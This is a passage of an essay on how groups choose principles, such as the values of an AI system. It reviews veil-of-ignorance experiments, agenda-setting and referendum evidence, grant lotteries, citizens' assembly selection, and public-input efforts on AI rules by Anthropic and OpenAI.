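Rawls predicted that people behind a veil of ignorance would unanimously agree on the difference principle. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested this with groups that had to choose unanimously a principle for distributing income before the members knew their own places in the distribution. The groups were able to agree, but instead of the difference principle they overwhelmingly preferred to maximize the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor.

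When researchers repeated the experiment with Polish students, most groups again reached a consensus, and individuals ranked the difference principle lowest. Teng, Yang and Wang review later veil experiments that used various decision rules and conclude that these too gave the principle little support. In two of them, 13.7% and 9% of subjects behaved as the principle requires. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014), Rawls wrote in 1995 that his own view was still the most reasonable, but that a liberal could reasonably replace the difference principle with a guaranteed sufficient minimum.

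A group that adopts the floor principle still has to decide how high the floor should be. Procedure P gave Mara, Ivo and Noor scores of 9, 1 and 5, and Q gave them 4 each. With a floor of 1, both qualify and P wins because its average is higher. With a floor of 2 only Q qualifies, and with a floor of 5 neither does. People who all agree on the principle could therefore disagree about P and Q for the same reason Harsanyi and Rawls did.

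The experiments also can't reproduce the risk that worried Rawls, that people might end up with something intolerable. The worst result in a laboratory is going home with less money than the others. Someone who accepts a low guaranteed minimum for an afternoon's earnings might well demand a higher one when the choice is about the values of a powerful AI.

In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) used the veil to change how people think about dilemmas (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*). In the footbridge case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people involved has a five-in-six chance of surviving if one person is pushed to save the other five, and a one-in-six chance otherwise. People who had first reasoned like this later made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma,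 a real donation to a more or less effective charity, and a policy question about self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to impartial thinking, and rule out anchoring (the pull of an earlier answer on a later one), probabilistic reasoning alone, and generally imagining other people's perspectives.

These dilemmas can't settle the argument between Harsanyi and Rawls. Somebody dies in the footbridge case whatever happens, so the worst result is the same either way and maximin ranks the two options equally. A deontologist would also object that asking the question this way leaves out what matters most to her, which is that somebody pushes the man. A chooser who looks only at her own odds of survival has no reason to consider that.

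Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, came closest to the choice that concerns Mara. They ran five studies with 2,508 participants, who had a financial incentive to choose carefully. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group, usually with harvesting in a game. Some knew their position in the group, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing it. Those behind the veil were more likely to choose a principle that told the assistant to prioritize the worst-off member. Differences in political views or attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this, and people behind the veil more often mentioned fairness unprompted.

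So the three groups of experiments lead to three different principles.

| Experiments | What people decided | What the veil favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Frohlich and colleagues | How to distribute income | The highest average above a floor |
| Huang and colleagues | Whom to save and where to give | The greatest total benefit |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Whom an AI assistant should help | Priority for the worst off |

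Google DeepMind (2023), in its account of the AI experiments, presents the veil as a method for finding consensus among people with diverse opinions. It may work for one well-defined question, but the principle people converge on seems to depend on which question they answer and which principles they can choose from, and the researchers decided both in all these experiments. The differences could also come from the kind of good involved, since people may want to guarantee everyone a minimum income but to save as many lives as possible. If so, someone would have to decide whether choosing an AI's values is more like distributing income or saving lives.

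### After the veil lifts

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people keep a principle chosen behind a veil once they learn who they are. In a second round, participants knew how the AI's help would affect them, and some had a selfish reason to switch. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice than those who had known their position from the start. This held both when participants read a description of the game and when they played it.

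This is the best evidence here that a remedy can make a choice more stable as well as fairer. It is limited, though, because the selfish reason to switch was a better harvest in a game, and participants played the second round without first living under the principle for years. Interviewed for PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they would like to see other uses of AI and a wider range of regions and cultures tested.

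Veils can also change the minds of people who already know what they stand to lose. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked Americans during the COVID-19 crisis whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first. Older participants tended to oppose this, but they tended to support it when asked what they would prefer if they did not know whether they were young or old. The result appeared in two online samples, of 414 and 1,276 people.

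The experiment shows that the veil removed the difference between old and young, which self-interest would explain, but it can't show that the veil removed only self-interest. A supporter of veils will say that the exercise removed a bias. An older person could reply that she had a sound reason for her first answer, such as that her life matters as much as anyone's, and that the exercise distracted her from it.

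### The order of the questions

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to have, and of which kinds. They set out to get the result they wanted by arranging the order in which members voted on the questions, and succeeded, as they describe in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (Levine and Plott 1977). They then tested the method on committees in the laboratory and concluded, in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978), that the club's decision could not be dismissed as an accident.

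Their agendas asked people to choose between sets of options, as when a club votes on whether to have a small or a large fleet before it votes on particular aircraft. This gives the person who sets the agenda more power than a series of votes between single options would. Among the nine versions of Mara who disagreed about X, Y and Z, Z beats each of the other endpoints in a pairwise vote, so it wins under any order of pairwise votes if everyone votes honestly. Suppose instead that the first vote is between one endpoint and the other two together, and each self votes for the side that contains her favourite.

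| First vote | Result of first vote | Final vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, or one of the others | Others, 5 to 4 | Z beats Y, 6 to 3 | Z |
| Y, or one of the others | Others, 6 to 3 | Z beats X, 5 to 4 | Z |
| Z, or one of the others | Others, 7 to 2 | Y beats X, 5 to 4 | Y |

An official who wants Y can get it by asking about Z first. The question sounds harmless and could easily come up by accident. If Z were the only procedure that involved other people, asking "Should Mara reflect alone or with others?" would have the same effect.

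The trick depends on how people vote when a set contains both their favourite and their least favourite option. A self at X who mainly fears ending up with Y would choose Z at once. If at least three of the seven selves at X and Y did this, Z would win the first vote. Plott and Levine therefore assume that each voter follows one of several decision rules with some probability. Someone setting an agenda has to guess both these probabilities and what people want.

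*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* claims only that someone can control a group's decision through the agenda alone in a range of circumstances, and it doesn't specify the limits of that range. One limit is probably how freely people can talk. According to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the effect is clear in committees whose members can hardly communicate. Members who can talk have a chance to notice the agenda's influence and agree to vote differently. This is some reason to hold a long public debate on the order of the questions before a vote on idealization procedures, and to worry more about votes that people cast alone on a screen.

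People may go along with a biased agenda even when they notice the bias. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, studied committees that vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals. Chairs who could choose the order used it to their own advantage, and members did little to punish them, because chairs reciprocated support more often than ordinary members did. A company that wrote the menu could similarly keep its critics cooperative by giving them something they wanted later.

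### Setters who had to bargain

Experiments on take-it-or-leave-it proposals found that proposers have less power than the theory predicts. The economist William Niskanen assumed that an agency which controls the agenda can impose its favourite among all the options that voters prefer to the status quo. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller gave people this control over the agenda in the laboratory. The monopoly let them bargain with the voters but not impose what they most wanted.

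The setter model helps to explain why. In the example with a reversion point of 20, the company got 80 because the median voter was indifferent between 80 and 20. She therefore loses nothing by refusing 80 and can hold out for something better. If she refuses every proposal above 65, the company does better to offer 65 than to end up at 20. This works only when refusing does her little harm. If the fallback is an unguided AI, refusing 90 would hurt the voter, so few people would believe her threat to do it. A committee of a few people can also hold out together far more easily than millions of voters who don't know one another.

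Adding a second proposer does not automatically solve the problem. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) had rival agenda setters make proposals to three-person committees, and concluded that simply duplicating an agency's functions was not enough. Dividing the agenda among several bodies has a weakness too, because setters who control separate parts of it may bargain with one another, as Eavey and Miller (1995) found in *Subcommittee Agenda Control*. Two AI companies that each drafted part of a menu might do the same, particularly if they wanted similar things.

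The company may have advantages besides agenda control. *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence* (Altfeld and Miller, 1984) distinguishes agenda control from expertise and varies both in the same kind of committee. Whoever writes a menu of idealization procedures would probably have both, since they would set the options and know more than anyone else about where each one leads.

### Accepting a method and getting a stable result

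The experiments on coins and lotteries mostly test whether people will accept a way of choosing. The second round of the AI game and the experiments on agendas test whether the choice stays the same when people learn more or somebody rearranges the questions. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. The flying club accepted its fleet, although a different agenda might well have led to another choice. Rearranging the questions can't change the odds of a fair coin, but most people reject the coin when a lot depends on it. The veil did fairly well on both tests in the AI game, but we can't infer from this which principle people behind a veil would choose for another question.

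None of these people chose an idealization procedure, and the results on acceptance probably carry over to that choice least well. People who lose out to a rival for a kidney or some money don't object to the prize itself, whereas Mara may object to Ivo's endpoint. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how willingly people would accept a fair draw among endpoints.

The second round of the AI game has a similar limitation. The participants wanted a good harvest both before and after the veil lifted, whereas Mara's procedure may change what she wants. If she later stood by her choice, that would be as weak a sign as an idealized self's approval of its own origins.

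The effects of wording and question order seem more likely to carry over to idealization procedures, because they don't depend much on what people are choosing. They could even be stronger there. Dutch students were familiar with coins and understood what it means to die in a hospital, yet their approval more than doubled when the wording changed from a coin to an equal chance. Few voters have settled opinions about extrapolation, so wording could sway them more.

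A closer experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask a group how to decide where to give a sum of money, and offer them a week of reading alone, a week of discussion with their families, or a draw between the two. Members would choose before anyone knew which charity each method would favour. The researchers would then run both methods, reveal the results, and ask whether members still wanted to give the money to the charity their chosen method had picked. Some would find that they had committed the group to a charity they disliked, which is closer to Mara's position than losing a kidney or a harvest. The experiment still could not show how people would react to a procedure that changed them far more than a week of reading does.

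## What referendums, public lotteries and consultations show

Governments, research funders and AI companies have used some of these remedies to make decisions with real consequences. Few of their records include a comparison group, and the choices were among budgets, laws and rules for chatbots, not among ways of idealizing anyone's values. But some of the records show how much the result depended on who wrote the proposal and on what would happen if it failed.

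### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school-budget votes were suitable for testing Romer and Rosenthal's prediction that a proposer gets more when rejection would be worse for the voters. If voters rejected the officials' proposed budget, the district could spend no more than a reversion amount that depended on the state constitution. In many districts this amount was too little to run the schools, and some closed for months.

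Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. A district whose budget was voted down could hold another vote.

| Vote | Districts voting | Budgets passed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 |
| Second | 42 | 25 |
| Third | 17 | 13 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 |

Every district ended up with an approved budget, although officials had conceded very little. In 32 of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, the second proposal was unchanged, slightly higher, or lower by no more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters voted once they feared the schools would close, and that some opponents changed their votes. In a Michigan district, voters rejected a budget and then passed it unchanged, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. Approval on the fourth attempt is therefore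 weak evidence that people liked the proposal.

The reversion amount affected the budgets officials proposed. Ladha and colleagues estimate that schools could not open on less than about $211 per student. Officials in districts with reversion amounts just below that threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than those proposed in districts just above it.

Voters also seem to have misjudged the reversion amount. It included state aid, which averaged $229 per student, but the estimates suggest that people voted as if the aid did not exist. For example, a district with $100 per student from local sources and $229 from the state could have opened its schools on $329, but voters who overlooked the aid would have expected them to close. A company that bluffs about what will happen if its proposal is rejected relies on the same kind of mistake.

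The evidence for this mistake is indirect, since Ladha and colleagues inferred it from spending rather than surveying voters. They found that an extra dollar of state aid led to an extra dollar of spending, with no cut in local taxes. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large districts instead used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar from 1981 to 1986. They agree with Ladha and colleagues, however, that spending depended on the decisions of school boards and administrators as well as on what the median voter wanted.

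The best evidence that the reversion amount matters, meaning what a district can spend if voters reject its budget, comes from a change in Oregon law. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost a vote could still spend at least as much as it had the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection.

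*Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 school districts in New York State and found that large districts behaved more as if they were trying to maximize their budgets, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted. So the protection that large electorates have against a series of votes may not extend to a single proposal.

Ratification can still restrain a proposer. Feld and Matsusaka compared Switzerland's 26 cantons from 1980 to 1998. They estimate that a canton that had to hold a referendum on any new spending above 2.5 million francs spent 19% less per person than one with no such rule. Frugal cantons may be more likely to adopt the rule, so it may not explain the whole difference. Politicians could evade it by splitting one expensive road into two cheaper ones, but the difference in spending suggests that they rarely did so. Similarly, a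 company could avoid a vote on a major change to an AI's values by releasing it as a series of minor updates, each too small to need one.

### Why new constitutions almost always pass

A vote on an idealization procedure may resemble a vote on a constitution more than a vote on a school budget, since both the procedure and the constitution determine how a society will make later decisions. *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, by Elkins and Hudson, covers nearly all the national constitutional referendums they could find up to 2016. Voters approved 168 of 179 new constitutions, or 94%, but only 277 of 451 amendments, or 61%.

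People are unlikely to agree more about a whole constitution than about one clause of it. Elkins and Hudson offer several explanations for the high pass rate of referendums on whole constitutions, and under most of them that rate is weak evidence of consent.

Governments can often choose whether to hold a referendum on a new constitution. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced one requiring a referendum for amendments, and only half of the 68 went to a referendum. If leaders mostly hold votes they expect to win, the pass rate measures how well they predict the results. Of the 11 new constitutions that failed at referendum, five went to a vote that the government was more or less obliged to hold, and four were projects of ambitious or autocratic leaders who seem to have misjudged the public. After Uruguay's voters rejected the military regime's constitution in 1980, the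 regime put some of its changes into effect anyway.

Some of the votes were not free. Amendments fail more often in more democratic countries, and many of the most lopsided results come from places where the official count is suspect. The 67 questions put to voters in Azerbaijan account for much of Asia's record of 122 approvals and two rejections.

Even in a fair vote, few people read a text of ten or twenty thousand words. Elkins and Hudson suspect that many voters have no real opinion of a full constitution and tend to say yes. Suppose 30% of voters study a draft and reject it by 60% to 40%, while the other 70% know little about it and approve it by 65% to 35%. The draft passes with 57.5%, although most of the voters who studied it were against it. Few voters would study the specification of an idealization procedure, so one could easily win a comfortable majority in this way.

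Bundling changes into one question also helps them pass, because voters who each dislike one part may accept the whole. In 1992 Canada's government asked a single, very general question about a package of constitutional changes. Two political scientists, Clarke and Kornberg, suggested that the government wanted to prevent people who objected to different parts from forming a majority against it. Canadians still rejected the package. When the Marshall Islands put 35 changes to voters as separate questions in 1995, only one passed.

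Pass rates also vary by type of proposal, even among the same voters. According to Kildea (2025), Australians have approved 8 of 45 constitutional changes proposed by federal governments and 9 of 12 proposed by state governments. He points out that federal proposals affect more interests, attract more scrutiny and opposition, and raise more fears that a change will be irreversible. All of this would apply to a vote on an AI's values, unless a company held the vote before opponents had time to organize.

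Voters often reject proposals from outside government. The Oregon Secretary of State counts 379 measures that citizens have put on the state's ballot by petition since 1902, of which 133 (35%) passed. New constitutions pass at a far higher rate. People who collect signatures have less control over timing than a government does, and they lose less when a proposal fails. So a low pass rate need not mean that the proposals were worse, and a healthy system of open nomination might well produce many rejections.

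### Two refusals in Chile

Chile's voters approved a process for writing a new constitution and then rejected two drafts. After mass protests in 2019, party leaders agreed to hold a referendum on replacing the 1980 constitution, which was written by a commission appointed by General Pinochet's military junta. In October 2020, 78% of voters chose to replace it, and about 80% wanted a fully elected convention to write the new one. In September 2022, 62% rejected the convention's draft.

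*How not to write a constitution* (Larrain, Negretto and Voigt, 2023) attributes the rejection of Chile's draft constitution partly to differences in who voted at each stage. Voting was voluntary in the 2020 referendum, when about half the electorate took part, and in the election of the convention, when 41.5% did. It was compulsory in the final vote, and turnout rose to about 86%, so many people who voted on the draft had not helped elect the convention that wrote it. About 40% of all eligible voters supported a new constitution in 2020 and about 52% rejected the draft in 2022, so both majorities could have occurred without anyone changing sides.

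Some people evidently did change their minds, though. Support for the draft in opinion polls averaged 56% in January 2022, before the convention's committees had published any clauses, and fell to 35% by May as the text took shape.

The convention's rules were supposed to force compromise. Each clause needed two thirds of the 155 members, or 104 votes, so any 52 members could block it. But the parties of the right were unusually unpopular when the convention was elected, and they won only 37 seats, too few to block a clause on their own. Six months later, they won 44% of the seats in the lower house of Congress.

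Chile changed many of the rules for its second attempt. Voting was compulsory from the start, independents could not run their own lists, and a committee of experts wrote a first draft. This time the right won about two thirds of the seats, more than the three fifths needed to approve a clause, and rewrote the experts' text. Voters rejected the result in December 2023 by 55.76% to 44.24%, according to DW's *Chile rejects second attempt to renew constitution* (2023). International IDEA's *Chile* (2023) puts turnout at 84.5%. The mismatch between the electorates can't be the whole explanation, since the second attempt removed it and still failed. Both times, a temporary majority could write the text without the other side's votes.

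*Why Chileans rejected new constitution proposals* (DW, 2023) quotes the political scientist Mariana Llanos as saying that the electorate "acted like the adult in the room". Final votes stopped two drafts that most people disliked. If Chile had asked people to approve only the procedure, the 2022 draft would have taken effect, and its drafters could truthfully have cited the 78% majority for that procedure. The same could happen if the public approved an idealization procedure in advance but had no say over its result.

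Chile's voters rejected both proposed drafts, which left the country with the constitution that 78% had voted to replace. Polls during 2023 still found that around 60% wanted a new one. Drafters can learn from a vote on a finished text that they have failed without learning what would succeed. France did better in 1946, when voters rejected a constitution drafted by two left-wing parties, then approved a revised one five months later. Rejection seems to work best when someone else is likely to write another draft.

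### Lots for research grants

Funding agencies have begun to use lotteries when reviewers have no reason to prefer one application over another. In 2022, the British Academy began a trial for its small research grants in which reviewers decide which applications are good enough to fund and a draw selects among them. The Swiss National Science Foundation funds the best proposals, rejects the weakest, and draws lots only among those close to the funding line.

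To decide which proposals are close to the funding cutoff, statisticians working with the Swiss foundation estimate each proposal's rank from the reviewers' scores, adjusting for how strict each reviewer is. They give each estimate an uncertainty range, and a proposal enters the draw if its range includes the rank of the last proposal the budget would cover. The foundation uses the range with a 50% probability of containing the true rank, but a 90% range would also be defensible.

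Suppose there is money for 30 of 100 proposals, and the wider range puts many more of them near the line.

| | 50% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Funded without a draw | Ranks 1–23 | Ranks 1–11 |
| Entered in the draw | Ranks 24–37 | Ranks 12–55 |
| Chance of winning the draw | 50% | 43% |

Under one rule, the proposal ranked 15th is certain of a grant and the one ranked 50th has no chance, while under the other the 15th will probably miss out and the 50th has a 43% chance. The agency can't control the draw, but it does control which proposals enter it. It can at least fix the rule before it sees any proposals, and it can defend the rule to applicants as a reflection of how precise its reviewers are. That defence assumes that a true ranking exists, which may not be the case for idealization procedures.

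Applicants to a grant lottery were more tolerant of it than Keren and Teigen's students were of the coin toss. New Zealand's Health Research Council has long used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a 2020 survey by Liu, Choy and colleagues, 63% of the 126 applicants who replied thought the lottery acceptable for those grants, but only 40% favoured one for other types of grant. Support was higher among people who had won, which makes the overall figure less reassuring, because the losers are the ones who need persuading. Several respondents supported a lottery only if reviewers had first removed ineligible proposals and funded outstanding ones.

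These records are weaker evidence on whether lotteries fund better research. The British Academy reported that its successful applicants became more diverse after the change, but all its applicants for these grants faced the new system at once. Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate the effect of the draw from that of the publicity, which may have encouraged different people to apply.

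### Choosing the odds for a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, who study a question and make recommendations. Organizers usually send invitations at random, and only a small share of those invited volunteer. Volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population, so organizers set quotas for traits such as age, sex, education and region. Many different panels may satisfy the quotas, and someone has to decide how likely each one is to be selected.

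Suppose a panel of two, chosen from six volunteers, must include one person under 40 and one over 40, and one from a town and one from the country.

- Ana and Ben are under 40 and live in a town.
- Cara and Filip are over 40 and live in the country.
- Dov is under 40 and lives in the country.
- Eli is over 40 and lives in a town.

Either of the first two volunteers can serve with Cara or Filip, which makes four possible panels, and Dov and Eli form a fifth. If each panel is equally likely, Dov and Eli each have a 20% chance of serving and everyone else has 40%. If Dov and Eli's panel instead has a one-in-three chance and the other four panels share the rest equally, each volunteer has a one-in-three chance. Most people would prefer the second method, since the volunteers have a claim to equal treatment and the panels do not. In this case, there is a good answer to what should get equal weight.

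Now suppose Filip drops out. Only three panels remain, and no odds can give the five volunteers equal chances.

| Method | Ana and Ben, each | Cara | Dov and Eli, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the lowest chance as high as possible | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Make the highest chance as low as possible | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Bailey Flanigan and colleagues addressed this problem in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). Their method can use many measures of how equal volunteers' chances of selection are. The version they put into practice raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. On data from ten real assemblies, it gave volunteers much fairer chances than the best earlier software, which found panels that met the quotas without anyone deciding what each volunteer's chance should be. By the time the paper appeared, organizers had used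 the new version to select more than 40 assemblies.

This seems to reduce arbitrariness. Nobody had chosen the earlier chances of selection, but organizers can publish the new ones and defend them to a volunteer who was not selected. The remaining dispute, between the two rows of the table, is narrower than the one it replaced. But the method takes the quotas and the pool of volunteers as given. Adding a quota for political opinion or dropping the one for education changes who can serve, and calculating the odds does not correct for the people who never answered the invitation. The organizers of a panel drawn by lottery to write a menu of idealization procedures would face the same choices, and it would be worth settling them before anyone knew who had volunteered.

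### Public input to AI rules

AI companies have also asked the public about rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The organizers wrote a short initial list of statements, and participants added more than 1,100. Software grouped people by how they voted, so that the organizers could favour statements that both main groups accepted.

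The organizers then turned the popular statements into a written set of principles, or constitution, merging those with nearly the same meaning. Merging mattered because Anthropic's training method picks a principle at random each time it compares two possible answers. If ten of fifty principles had restated one idea, that idea would have guided about a fifth of the comparisons. So the organizers had to judge which statements were near-copies, as someone weighting an ensemble of procedures would.

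Roughly half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small model on each. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias about social groups. This is one of the few cases with a proper comparison, since the models differed mainly in their constitutions. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

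In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to questions about values. It compared their rankings with the answers that best fit its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI staff drew up possible changes to the document, adopted some, and postponed or declined others. Because OpenAI had written the document, chosen the questions and supplied the answers, participants could show which of these answers they preferred but could hardly propose a different kind of rule.

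Anthropic moved further from public voting with the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Its staff wrote the document, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

Participants could not reject the result in any of these cases. Chile's voters could, although they had less influence over individual clauses because they were voting on a finished text. A company that consults the public can accept only the suggestions it likes and still describe its rules as shaped by public input. To find out whether people consent to the rules, it would have to let them reject them and tell them in advance what would happen if they did.
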